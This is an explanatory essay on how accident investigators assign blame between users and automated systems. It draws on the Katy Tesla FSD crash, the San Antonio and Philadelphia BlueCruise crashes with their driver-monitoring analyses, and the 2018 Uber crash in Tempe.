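Causes have causes, so every investigator needs a rule for when to stop. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen thought that in practice investigators work backwards until the information runs out or they reach something familiar and abnormal that explains the accident and has a known remedy. A user's error usually meets the second condition, because it is close to the accident, everyone understands inattention, and an organisation can always retrain or dismiss somebody.

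After an ambulance helicopter crashed in Frisco, Colorado, in 2015, the NTSB drafted a probable cause that centred on the pilot. Board member Robert Sumwalt objected, in remarks that Aerossurance reproduced, that this "points to the last person who made the last mistake". In the final version, the Board named a hydraulic check that had drained the pressure and the lack of a noticeable alert in the probable cause, and moved the pilot's actions to the contributing factors. The Board had the same evidence for both versions but changed its judgement about how far back to trace the cause.

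Missing information also tends to count against the user. Johnson and Holloway noted that most investigating agencies have a small core staff and too few specialists in areas such as software forensics. An agency that can interview a pilot but can't analyse the software will know much more about the pilot's mistakes than about the software's faults. Records can also be misleading. *Unreliable numbers*, a paper on badly designed number entry, points out that if a device mishandles a user's attempt to correct an error, its log may record the result as what the user asked for.

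Methods have a similar effect. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009), Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel examined eight Swedish manuals for accident investigators. They argued that each manual assumed a model of how accidents happen, which directed investigators towards some causes and away from others, and so affected what organisations later fixed. An investigator who sees an accident as a chain of events will look for the person who started it. A form with ten boxes for operator error and one for "equipment" is likely to produce mostly findings of operator error. The study examined only manuals, so it is evidence of what investigators were told to look for. Good investigators may look further than their manual requires.

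When these pressures combine, the person nearest an automated system can take the blame for its failure, even if they had little control over what it did. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argued that the person who absorbs the blame protects the system and its makers. Her main cases were the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France 447.

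Two case studies can't show how common this is, and whether the user had "little control" needs checking in each case. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at her phone. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She took all the blame in the criminal courts, as Elish's idea would predict. But she could have braked if she had been watching, so she had more control than "little control" suggests. The NTSB included her distraction in the probable cause and listed Uber's weak oversight of its drivers and its failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors. Whether a user becomes a crumple zone may therefore depend on which body investigates.

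### The case against looking further back

Investigators can also blame the organisation too readily. James Reason, a British psychologist, did much to turn their attention from operators to organisations. In his "Swiss cheese" model, a system's defences are slices with holes in them, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are active errors by operators, and others are latent conditions, such as poor training, that may have existed for years. By the late 1990s, however, he was asking whether the search for remote causes had gone too far.

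He argued that remote factors often explain very little. Commercial pressure and a weak safety culture exist in many organisations that have no accident, so they can't explain why a particular organisation had one. The report's readers often can't change them either. Since every organisation has shortcomings, an investigator who looks for long enough will always find some.

Mark Young, Steven Shorrock and colleagues made a related criticism in *Who Moved My (Swiss) Cheese?* (2004). They thought investigators had begun to treat Reason's model as a template and felt obliged to find an organisational failing behind every error, even when the causal link was weak. Sometimes the error at the controls is the most important thing to understand. A report that plays it down can leave out a useful lesson, as the BEA complained about the Ethiopian report on flight 302.

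These objections are strong against remote factors, such as NHTSA's inaction before the Delray Beach crash, but weak against factors like the interval before Autopilot's first warning. That interval was a number in the crashed car's software. Tesla could change it, and investigators could calculate whether a shorter one would have produced a warning in time. Design decisions like this are usually closer to the accident than the word "latent" implies, so Reason's doubts do not justify a general practice of ending the inquiry at the user.

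### The crash in Katy, Texas

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, near Houston, and killed Martha Avila, 76, who was inside. The driver told police he had been using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a Level 2 system. Avila's family sued Tesla, claiming in part that the technology failed to detect the end of the road and stop, according to Transport Topics (2026).

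Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, gave a different account on social media three days after the crash. He wrote that the driver had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator all the way down, and that the pedal was still down after the impact. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which quoted the post, also reported that the driver was not drunk and was cooperating with police. By 2 July the authorities had arrested the driver on a manslaughter charge, according to ABC News' *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman* (2026).

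The NTSB published the first official findings on 15 July, in *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). The street had a speed limit of 30 mph and ended at a junction where drivers had to turn right. The car went straight on at more than 70 mph, in daylight and on a dry road. Data from the car indicated that the driver had engaged FSD and then overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100%.

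If the data are right, the car reached that speed on a residential street because of the accelerator pedal, not the software. That seriously weakens any claim that the car accelerated by itself. It doesn't mean that the driver lied to the police, since he had turned FSD on.

The data don't show why he pressed the pedal. He may have mistaken it for the brake, become ill, pressed it on purpose or reacted to something the software had just done. These explanations have very different implications for his fault and for the design, but all of them would produce the same pedal reading. A driver who meant to brake would probably also keep pressing after the impact, so Elluswamy's detail about the pedal doesn't show intent.

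The NTSB has not said what FSD was doing after the override either. According to Transport Topics, Elluswamy said the system "wasn't engaged", but a Tesla can keep steering while the driver overrides its speed control with the accelerator, as happened at Key Largo. Investigators also need to know what warnings the car gave and whether it should have limited its own power.

Carmakers have reason to let drivers override automation, because a driver may need full power to escape danger. Some cars already cut power if the driver floors the accelerator with an obstacle close ahead, though mostly at low speed. Tesla's critics would have to show that a similar limit was feasible in these conditions and wouldn't cause other crashes.

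Some news outlets assigned cause before the investigators did. Fortune (2026) carried an Associated Press story that interpreted the findings as suggesting that the software was not to blame. The summary at the top of The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* said the NTSB had found that the driver, "not FSD, caused" the crash. The NTSB had made no such finding. It described its information as preliminary and said all aspects of the crash were still under investigation. As of early August, it had not determined a probable cause. NHTSA had opened a separate investigation.

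### Reconstructing the user's view

To guard against hindsight, an investigator can build a timeline of only the information that had reached the user by each moment, including what the screen showed, which sounds were audible, what the instructions said and how the product had behaved before. Anything that became known later goes in a separate column. The investigator then asks what the user probably thought was happening, and whether the user's action made sense given that belief.

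In the Katy case, this means finding out what FSD did in the seconds before the driver pressed the pedal, and whether he often used the accelerator to speed it up. Interviewers should get his account before they show him the logs, because people revise their memories to fit what they learn later.

A careful reconstruction of an accident can count against the user. Reconstructing the Key Largo crash makes George McGee's conduct beforehand look worse, because he had already ignored many of Autopilot's warnings. It also counts against Tesla, whose software kept letting him turn Autopilot back on.

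An investigator should treat designers the same way, by establishing what test results, complaints and earlier incidents the company had when it released the version that failed, and judging the decision to release it on those. For more remote factors, the investigator should write out each step between the factor and the accident, and check how often the same factor was present when nothing went wrong. If a step rests on a guess, the investigator should say so.

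### The substitution test

Neil Johnston, an airline pilot and human-factors specialist, proposed the substitution test in the 1990s, and Reason made it widely known. The investigator imagines replacing the user with a competent person of similar training and experience, who has the same information and is under the same pressures. If the replacement would probably have acted the same way, blaming the individual explains little, and the investigator should examine what both would have shared, such as the product and the training. If the replacement would have acted differently, there is more reason to look at the individual.

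The test is about fault and does not remove anyone from the list of causes. Even if most supervisors would have been looking at their phones during a quiet night with the pallet truck, this supervisor's inattention would still be a cause of the injury.

The easiest way to run the test is to ask colleagues what they would have done, but hindsight affects their answers. People who know that a crash followed tend to say they would have looked up. A better method is to put comparable people in a simulator without telling them what is coming, though this was no longer possible with MCAS once every 737 pilot had heard of it. Records from many users can also help. When NHTSA reviewed 956 Autopilot crashes, it found many different drivers failing in similar ways, so it didn't have to imagine what another driver would have done.

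Choosing the comparable person is harder for consumer products than for airliners. Airline pilots hold the same licences and train to common standards, while people who use a driver-assistance system or an AI agent range from experts to beginners. A designer who wants to shift blame to the user has a reason to compare that user with an expert. It is fairer to compare the user with the people the company sold or offered the product to.

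The test also gives a yes-or-no answer to a question about proportions. Suppose 95 out of 100 comparable supervisors would have noticed the pallet truck's alert. The supervisor who missed it then fails the test, and an investigator might attribute the accident to her. But if the designer's trucks sound that alert 10,000 times a year, about 500 alerts will go unnoticed even if every supervisor is competent. If the investigator estimates the proportion and reports it with how often the alert is relied on, the designer can see how many misses to expect and act on that, whether or not the supervisor was at fault.

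## Which tests show that a warning was too weak?

The NTSB tested a warning system in unusual detail when it investigated two fatal crashes involving Ford's hands-free BlueCruise. In San Antonio, the car alerted the driver early enough for him to avoid the crash, but he soon looked away again. In Philadelphia, the driver was probably looking at a phone held where the car's camera would register her as watching the road. The tests show that Ford's monitoring was weak, but it is less clear whether better monitoring would have prevented either crash.

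### Comparing the alert rules with the driver's glances

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a man driving a Ford from San Antonio to Houston on Interstate 10 hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane. The Honda's driver, who died, had a blood alcohol level nearly four times the Texas standard for presuming intoxication, but the NTSB could not establish why he had stopped. The road was straight, lit and nearly empty, and a driver ahead of the Ford had changed lanes to avoid the Honda.

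The Ford driver told police that he was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. Officers found no sign that he had been drinking. He was probably using the screen as Ford intended, so his distraction was easy to foresee.

BlueCruise gave its first alert after the driver had looked away for five seconds. If the driver still did not look back, the car added a continuous sound and a vibration, and eventually braked. But a glance as short as 0.2 seconds could restart the count, so a driver who kept glancing up would never reach the later stages.

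The car alerted this driver 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the impact. Its camera recorded his gaze for the last five seconds. He looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and after each look he glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. He watched the road for one second out of five. Each glance at the road restarted the software's count of how long he had looked away, and the software classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

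An investigator can find this kind of weakness by applying the product's own rule to what the user did. In this case, Ford's rule rated a man "attentive" even though he spent 80% of the time looking at a screen and then hit a car without braking. None of his glances exceeded the two seconds that NHTSA recommends as a maximum for in-car devices, so each one seems acceptable on its own, but the danger came from the pattern of glances, which the rule did not measure.

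Experiments that the NTSB cites suggest that whether he could have recognised the Honda in 0.4 seconds depends on what he expected to see. In one study, half of the video clips contained a hazard, and younger participants needed about a quarter of a second to reach 80% accuracy, while older ones needed 0.45 seconds. In another, only 1% of the clips contained a hazard, and participants who had just a brief view missed 57% of the hazards. A stopped car on an empty highway at night is closer to the second case. It is also harder to recognise than the sudden hazards in those clips, because the driver has to see it growing larger to realise that it isn't moving. A look of 0.2 seconds is therefore poor evidence that a driver has taken in the road ahead.

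### Applying a stricter standard

To get the top car safety rating from the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), a car must alert a driver who looks away from the road for more than three seconds at a time, or for a total of ten seconds within any 30. The ten-second count restarts only after the driver looks at the road for two seconds.

The NTSB compared these rules with Ford's but did not apply them to the San Antonio driver's glances. The calculation below does, but it is approximate because the alerts are the only indication of where he was looking for most of the half-minute before the crash.

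The Board's total is also too high. It wrote that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, but that figure includes the whole of the long glance that set off the first alert. The alert came 29 seconds before the impact, so most of that glance happened before the 30 seconds began. Without that earlier part, the total is about 10 to 13 seconds.

Ford's second alert could have followed either five or eight seconds of looking away, because a driver who is looking at the instrument display gets a silent visual alert first and a chime three seconds later. When the driver in this crash looked back at the road is also unknown, but the car sent its last monitoring record 6 seconds before the impact. In the Philadelphia crash, the equivalent record marked the end of an alert, when the driver's eyes returned to the road, and the calculation assumes the same here. It also assumes that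 the driver looked at the road for two seconds between the first alert and his second long glance, and that an alert does not restart the ten-second count.

| Event, in seconds before impact | If Ford's second alert followed 5 seconds away | If it followed 8 seconds away |
|---|---|---|
| Second long glance begins | 13 | 16 |
| Euro NCAP's three-second alert | 10 | 13 |
| Ford's actual alert | 8 | 8 |
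| Euro NCAP's ten-second alert | About 2 | About 6 |

Under the European rules, he would have received his second warning two to five seconds earlier, and then another. In a simulator study cited by the NTSB, drivers who had looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of two seconds to respond to a hazard. A further alert two seconds before the impact would therefore have come too late, but one six seconds before it would have left him time to brake or change lanes. Ford's data do not show which column applies.

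Even the alert at 6 seconds might have failed. The driver had already received one at 8 seconds, with the Honda in view and ample room to stop, and within about three seconds he was looking at the screen again. Another chime might have prompted another brief glance. But an earlier alert might have changed everything he did afterwards. Tesla raised the same difficulty about longer lockouts in the Key Largo case.

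The two-second look is the more promising part of the European standard. If Ford's alert had kept sounding until the driver had watched the road for two seconds, he would have had a better chance of noticing that the Honda was not moving. Such an alert would go further than Euro NCAP's rule, which uses the two-second look only to restart the count. A designer would need to test whether it irritated drivers so much that they stopped using the system or found ways around it.

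A stricter standard may also be newer than the product being judged. The NTSB used the October 2025 version of the Euro NCAP protocol, but the car was a 2022 model. Two American organisations, Consumer Reports and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), had rated BlueCruise favourably against its competitors. The standard's date hardly matters for preventing the next crash, because the standard shows what designers can now do, but it is fairer to judge whether Ford was at fault in 2022 by comparing BlueCruise with what other companies were selling then.

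### Re-enacting the Philadelphia crash

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, a 23-year-old woman was driving a Ford through a work zone on Interstate 95 with BlueCruise in hands-free mode. A Toyota had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Hyundai and pushed it into the Toyota, killing the drivers of both stopped cars.

The car's software recorded that she had looked at the road throughout the last five seconds, and it classed her as attentive with high confidence. But the one image the camera saved, from 2 seconds before the impact, showed her sitting upright with her eyes open and her thumb wrapped around a dark, straight-edged object near the top of the steering wheel. Phone records showed no call or text at that moment, and neither the police nor the NTSB could examine the phone, so the Board concluded only that she was "likely"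 using the phone.

In November 2024, investigators tested whether the camera could have missed a phone in that position. At a Ford facility in Michigan, they adjusted the steering column of a matching car until the camera's live field of view matched the crash image. Then they seated a driver with his face, shoulders, forearms and fingers in the same positions as hers. He held a phone with only its bottom edge visible to the camera.

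Ford ran the monitoring system in the parked car as if BlueCruise were on. The driver looked at the phone and at markers on the windscreen and just below it, and said "done" each time he had fixed his gaze. Investigators then noted how the software had classified where he was looking. They had placed the markers far enough from the edge of the windscreen zone to allow for the camera's known error of up to 4.1 degrees.

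| Where the driver looked | No phone | Phone upright | Phone sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the phone | Not applicable | Road | Road |
| Top of the steering wheel | Instruments | Hidden by phone | Hidden by phone |
| Windscreen, either side | Road | Road | Road |
| Just below the windscreen, right | Instruments | Instruments | Instruments |
| Just below the windscreen, left | Instruments | Instruments | Alternated between the two |

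The software classed a look at the phone as a look at the road in both positions. The other rows show that the camera could usually tell the windscreen from the area just below it, so the error with the phone did not come from a faulty camera or from software that classed every gaze as attentive.

It was still a small test, with one driver in one parked car. The driver was a man three inches taller than the woman in the crash, so he may have sat at a different distance from the wheel. Ford also supplied the tools and helped run the test, though this is less of a worry because the result went against Ford's interests.

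The re-enactment shows what the system would have allowed the driver to do, but not whether she did it. The NTSB's finding accordingly states only that the limitation "would have permitted" her to use her phone without an alert. To show that a weak warning contributed to an accident, an investigator also needs evidence that the user was relying on the weakness, or at least that nothing else explains the failure to respond. In Philadelphia, there were two other strong explanations.

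### Alcohol and speed in Philadelphia

The driver told police that she had been drinking, and officers noticed the smell of alcohol and her bloodshot eyes. She refused a police blood test. A hospital test about three and a half hours after the crash found 0.126 grams of alcohol per decilitre of serum, the liquid part of the blood. The NTSB converted this to a whole-blood figure and allowed for the alcohol her body would have eliminated by then. It estimated that her level at the time of the crash was 0.14 to 0.19, above the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment.

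A separate blood test found the active ingredient of cannabis, but nobody had recorded when the sample was taken. In frequent users, the concentration it found can remain long after the effects have worn off. The Board therefore wrote only that cannabis "may have" worsened her impairment.

A driver with that much alcohol in her blood might have failed to respond even if she had been looking straight at the Hyundai. Ford's camera could not have helped with this, because Ford designed it to detect distraction, not impairment. An alert about the phone would have had to work on a drunk driver. There is some evidence that she noticed the alerts, since the car issued one 26 seconds before the crash and her eyes were back on the road three seconds later. But the NTSB suspected that she moved the phone into her line of sight to avoid further alerts. If she did, the alert only changed where she held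 the phone.

She was also driving at about 72 mph where the limit was 45. At 45 mph, she could have had the Hyundai in view for nearly eight seconds instead of five, unless the car ahead, which swerved around the Hyundai shortly before the crash, was blocking her view. That speed was also within the range in which the Ford's emergency braking had performed well in tests, which went up to about 50 mph with a stationary car ahead.

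Ford offered a feature that adjusts the cruising speed to the posted limit, but drivers could use BlueCruise without it or set it to allow up to 20 mph over the limit. The NTSB listed this inadequate integration as a contributing factor.

The evidence for this is weaker than the wording suggests. The Board inferred that the feature was off because 72 mph is more than 20 mph above the work-zone limit. That inference holds only if the camera had read the temporary signs. The car's map still showed the normal limit of 55 mph, and if the feature was using that limit, it would have allowed her to drive at up to 75 mph. The car did not record whether the feature was on or what limit it had detected.

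Ford would have had to reduce the margin as well as make the feature compulsory, since she could otherwise have set it to allow 65 mph in the work zone. The car's data show that she was already driving at about 77 mph nearly two minutes before the crash, when BlueCruise was not engaged. If BlueCruise had not allowed that speed, she might have slowed down or driven just as fast without it.

The speed control was a plausible contributing factor, because a lower cap would have made the crash less likely if she had kept using BlueCruise. But it does not clearly pass the but-for test.

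### What users do after an alert

An investigator can also look beyond the crash at how users normally respond to the warning. According to the NTSB, Mueller and colleagues (2025) found that drivers using partial automation that required hands on the wheel triggered an initial hands-off warning once every 3.2 miles on average, or about once every three minutes at 65 mph.

A warning that comes so often has become a routine part of using the car. The drivers may still have responded each time by promptly touching the wheel, as the Williston driver did, and then let go again. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy (2026), described what appears to be the same study when she opened the Board's meeting on the two Ford crashes. She said that drivers learn the sequence of alerts and "find windows of opportunity" for other activities.

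Response time is a misleading measure of a warning's strength, because a driver who obeys every alert within a second and looks away again two seconds later would score well. More useful measures are how long users stay attentive after an alert and how often they soon need another. In the San Antonio crash, the second alert came 21 seconds after the first. If Ford's records showed that many owners needed two alerts within half a minute, the driver's behaviour would look typical and the design would need attention, whereas if hardly any did, his own conduct would explain more of the crash.

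Research on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens, gives reason to expect the first result. Experiments since the 1940s have found that people get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch. Homendy cited a 2001 study in which air traffic controllers were worse at detecting conflicts between aircraft when they monitored passively than when they controlled the traffic, especially when it was heavy.

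The NTSB cites several studies on real roads with similar results, in which drivers looked away for longer, or used their phones and car screens more, when partial automation was on. It also cites a survey of people who owned such cars, in which the proportion who were comfortable treating their system as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% across three manufacturers. This spread suggests that design or marketing affects how much people trust the automation, although different brands may also attract different buyers.

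The San Antonio driver was still one of the causes, because he knew the system well after driving the car for more than 11,000 miles, and he could have watched the road. But a designer who relies on users to do something people generally do badly should expect a steady number of failures, and can estimate that number before selling the product.

### Testing a warning on people who resemble the users

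In its 2016 guidance on medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines "use error" as an action, or a failure to act, that differs from what the manufacturer expected and leads to a result the user did not expect. If a nurse enters 50 on an infusion pump instead of 5.0, that is a use error whether the cause was carelessness or a decimal point that was hard to see. The term lets investigators record what happened before they decide who was responsible.

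The manufacturer lists the tasks in which an error could cause serious harm. It then asks people who resemble the real users to perform those tasks with the finished device in realistic conditions, after no more training than real users would get. Observers record errors and near misses, then ask each participant what they think went wrong. If a dangerous error keeps occurring, the manufacturer should look for a design change that would prevent it.

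An accident investigator could use the same method. For the San Antonio crash, the investigator would recruit ordinary Ford owners, ask them to follow directions to a charging station in a simulator with BlueCruise on, and place a stopped car in the lane. If most of them hit the car or braked very late, this would support a finding against the design much more strongly than one driver's conduct can. The experiment would also be a practical form of the substitution test.

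Testing a warning in simulated use is likely to reveal common errors but not rare ones. The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each group of users. If one user in ten makes a certain error, there is a 79% chance that at least one of 15 participants will make it. If the rate is one in a hundred, the chance is only 14%. An error that rare could still cause many accidents in a product with a million users.

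The other weakness, which matters more for automation, is that people in a test know they are being watched and expect something to happen, whereas complacency develops over weeks of uneventful use. A one-hour session will show whether people notice and understand an alert on their first day, but not whether they still care about it after 11,000 miles. To measure that, a designer has to follow users over time, as Mueller and colleagues did, or study records from products already in use.

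### Whether the hazard needed a warning at all

Safety engineers generally try to design a hazard out first. If they cannot, they add a guard that works without the user's help, and they rely on warnings only for the risk that remains. The FDA recommends the same order for medical devices. Warnings come last because, unlike a design that removes the hazard, they work only if the user notices, understands and acts on them in time.

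When a warning fails, an investigator should therefore ask whether the designer could have removed the need for it. Ford had done this in one respect by limiting its hands-free mode to certain mapped highways. Drivers therefore could not use it on roads with crossing traffic, whereas they could use Autopilot on such a road at Williston. The NTSB gave Ford credit for this limit.

Ford let drivers use the hands-free mode at up to 80 mph, although its adaptive cruise control did not respond to stationary vehicles above 65 mph. Between those speeds, avoiding a stopped car depended mainly on the driver, and the alerts were the main safeguard if the driver wasn't paying attention. The hands-on mode worked at up to 113 mph, a limit the Board called "clearly excessive", although it played no part in either crash.

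The table compares several possible changes. The assessments are inferences from the NTSB's evidence and not its findings.

| Change | Type | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent an impaired person from driving the car | Design out | No effect, as the Ford driver showed no sign of impairment | Would have prevented the trip if the technology worked |
| No hands-free mode in work zones | Design out | No effect | Might have helped, if the driver had then paid more attention |
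| Keep BlueCruise close to the posted speed limit | Design out | Little effect, as the car was about 5 mph over | Likely to help if the driver kept using BlueCruise |
| Stop drivers from turning off emergency braking | Guard | No effect, as it was already on | No effect, as it was already on |
| Alert drivers to repeated short glances | Warn | Might have helped | Little or no effect, as the software classed her gaze as on the road |
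| Detect a phone in the line of sight | Warn | No known effect | Might have helped, if she responded |

The changes that depend on warnings have the least certain benefits, but designing the hazard out is not always better. If Ford had capped the hands-free mode at 65 mph, cars using it would have been slower than much of the traffic on a 70 mph highway, which is also risky. Making the cruise control respond to stationary objects at high speed would bring back the false braking Ford wanted to avoid, and a driver behind could hit a car that braked for no reason.

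The downside of restricting partial automation depends on how much good the automation does. A 2024 IIHS study compared cars from two manufacturers with and without partial automation, and found no reduction in crash rates beyond what features such as emergency braking already achieved. If that is typical, a designer who restricts the automation gives up convenience but not safety. However, the cars were from model years 2013 to 2019, so the finding may not apply to current systems.

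Designers can also keep the driver involved, an option between restriction and warning. Some systems let the driver steer along with the automation and hold the car less precisely in the centre of the lane. The NTSB cites evidence that drivers of these cars stay more engaged because they can feel that the steering is imperfect. A company that sells hands-free driving gives up this benefit, which is limited to systems that require hands on the wheel.

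### What reached the probable cause

Four of the report's 20 findings concern the monitoring. Finding 15 was that Ford's system did not effectively mitigate distraction, because brief glances restarted the timer. Finding 16 was that the San Antonio crash showed the need to analyze glances over a longer period. Finding 17 concerned the phone in the Philadelphia crash, and finding 18 was that national performance standards are needed. The NTSB recommended that Ford redesign the monitoring in its new vehicles and that NHTSA require better monitoring from every manufacturer. In a press release, the NTSB (2026) described the monitoring as "ineffective at detecting driver distraction or disengagement".

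Yet the Board did not list the weakness in either statement of probable cause, even as a contributing factor. The only shortcomings of the Ford cars it listed were the automation's inability to respond to the stationary Honda and, in Philadelphia, the poorly integrated speed control. After the 2018 Mountain View crash, by contrast, the Board had listed Tesla's ineffective monitoring as a contributing factor.

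The Board does not explain the difference. It may have doubted that better monitoring would have changed the outcome. That doubt is reasonable in Philadelphia because of the alcohol, but the omission is harder to defend in San Antonio. The system classed the driver as attentive while he was mostly looking at a screen, and a stricter rule might have given him another alert in time to respond. That is enough to make the crash less probable, which is ICAO's test for a contributing factor. The Board included the speed control in the Philadelphia statement on evidence that was no stronger.

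These statements report that two drivers relied too much on automation, but omit that the car had rated both of them as attentive in their last five seconds.

Ford's reply shows how much wording matters. The company said the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to Alexandra Skores's CNN report *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*. It also said it would give the recommendations "serious consideration". The trade publication CBT News reported that Ford noted that one of the drivers was impaired.

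Both of Ford's points are fair, but neither answers the findings about monitoring. The Board had not reported a broken part. The timer restarted after 0.2 seconds because Ford had designed it to, and a system can work as its designer intended and still give too weak a warning. US vehicle law counts faults in design and performance as possible defects, so the absence of "quality defects" does not settle whether BlueCruise has a safety-related defect. Impairment helps to explain the Philadelphia crash but not the Ford driver's behaviour in San Antonio.

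That question is for NHTSA to answer. It opened an inquiry in April 2024 and upgraded it in January 2025 to an engineering analysis, EA25001, which CBT News' *NHTSA escalates probe into Ford’s BlueCruise following fatal crashes* explains is required before the agency can decide on a recall. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), the summary that opened the analysis, puts the number of cars at 129,222. The agency had reviewed 32 crashes and 2,004 other reports involving Ford vehicles with partial automation. Besides the two fatal crashes, it identified four in which a Ford hit a stopped or slow vehicle or another stationary object in its lane. Many of the other reports came from owners who expected the car to slow for a vehicle ahead and had to brake hard when it did not.

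NHTSA wrote that limits on detecting stationary vehicles at highway speed and at night "appear to be factors" in the collisions. It said the cruise control starts ignoring stationary objects at 62 mph, while the NTSB gave 65 mph. NHTSA also planned to study whether drivers could respond when the system reached its limits, which would require evidence about the drivers as well as the sensors.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25001-01*, sent to Ford in June 2025, defined the alleged defect as a failure to avoid or mitigate a crash with something in front of the car, but many of its questions were about people. It asked Ford how well owners' expectations matched what BlueCruise could do, what research Ford had on drivers' reaction times, and how the design kept drivers engaged when no alert was sounding. It also asked for every form of misuse Ford had considered during development and the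 total distance owners had driven with BlueCruise on. These questions cover much of what the NTSB had criticised NHTSA for leaving out of the Williston inquiry. NHTSA does not appear to have closed the analysis or announced a BlueCruise recall as a result of it.

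## Which methods of analysis bring design decisions into the account?

An investigator can test a warning only after thinking of it as a possible cause. Methods of accident analysis should help, because they set out which questions to ask and how far back to go. Researchers have applied eight of them to the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona. The broader methods bring in more of the designer's decisions, but also factors that made no difference to the crash. Two analysts using the same method often produce different lists of factors.

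### The crash in Tempe

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing a self-driving system that it had built into a Volvo XC90. The system did all the driving on a mapped route, and an operator, an Uber employee in the driver's seat, was responsible for watching the road and taking over in emergencies. Uber was therefore both the designer and the deployer. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

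The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's logs and cameras.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No detection yet | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle" | Looking down |
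| 1.5 | Sees an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises that a collision is imminent and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel |

The entries in the software's column result from design decisions. Each time the software changed its classification of an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not determine that Herzberg was walking across the road. Uber had also not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

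The second decision concerned emergency braking. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², about three quarters of the car's maximum on that road, the software waited one second without alerting the operator. Uber wanted to prevent violent braking for false alarms and to give the operator time to take over. If the collision was unavoidable after that second, the software did not brake hard to reduce the impact.

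Finally, Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was on. Both companies said that the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and might interfere, and that the car's brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands.

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, streamed a television show on her phone for the whole trip, against company rules. She was looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. Uber had cameras pointed at its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. About five months before the crash, the company had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

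The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to a poor safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

That statement covers the three design decisions only as something that better risk assessment might have caught. They appear in the report's findings, where the Board wrote that the emergency-braking design and the loss of Volvo's system had increased the risks of testing. The Board reasoned that a system under development will fail, so safety depends on the protections around it. That is a good reason not to treat the misclassification of the pedestrian as the main cause, but it doesn't explain why the statement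 leaves out the loss of Volvo's braking, which was one of those protections.

The criminal case was even narrower, because it left Uber out. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation.

### A chain of events

The simplest method is "five whys", which Toyota made popular in its factories. The investigator asks why the accident happened, then asks the reason for each answer until reaching something worth fixing. The facts from Tempe support at least two chains of answers.

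| | Starting with the operator | Starting with the software |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the car hit Herzberg? | The operator did not brake | The software did not brake |
| Why? | She was looking at her phone | It recognised the danger too late |
| Why? | Nobody had stopped her from using it | It kept losing track of where Herzberg had been |
| Why? | Supervisors rarely watched the recordings | Uber had not made it keep an object's history after reclassifying it |
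| Why? | Uber had no manager whose only job was safety | Uber counted on the operator to handle what the software could not |

Both chains are accurate, and the method gives no reason to prefer one or to follow both. Someone who starts with the operator reaches company oversight without coming to any decision about the software. Neither chain includes Volvo's braking protection, because it was switched off and so did nothing that night to prompt a "why".

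The closest equivalent in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, by Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, is Sequential Timed Event Plotting, which gives each person and machine its own row on a timeline. The separate rows make it harder to follow one chain of events and overlook the others. The analysis recorded that Uber's engineers had disabled Volvo's braking, but it left out management and regulators, so it could not show why the engineers had done so.

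### Sorting errors into levels

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) is a checklist based on James Reason's Swiss cheese model. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed it for aviation. The analyst begins with unsafe acts, then works through the preconditions for those acts, unsafe supervision and organisational influences, choosing from a set of categories at each level.

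For the Tempe crash, Stanton and colleagues recorded the operator's lost awareness of the road as a perceptual error and her alleged use of the phone as a "routine violation". They classified the disabled Volvo system and the misclassification of Herzberg as preconditions, under "technological environment". At the supervisory level, they found that Uber had given one person too many tasks and had not identified operators' risky behaviour. At the organisational level, they found that the company had not looked for such behaviour when planning the tests.

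The checklist helps because an analyst who reaches "technological environment" has to write something there. But the category makes a decision about the car's design look like part of the operator's surroundings. To account for the designer properly, the analyst would also have to enter the item at the organisational level and ask who approved it.

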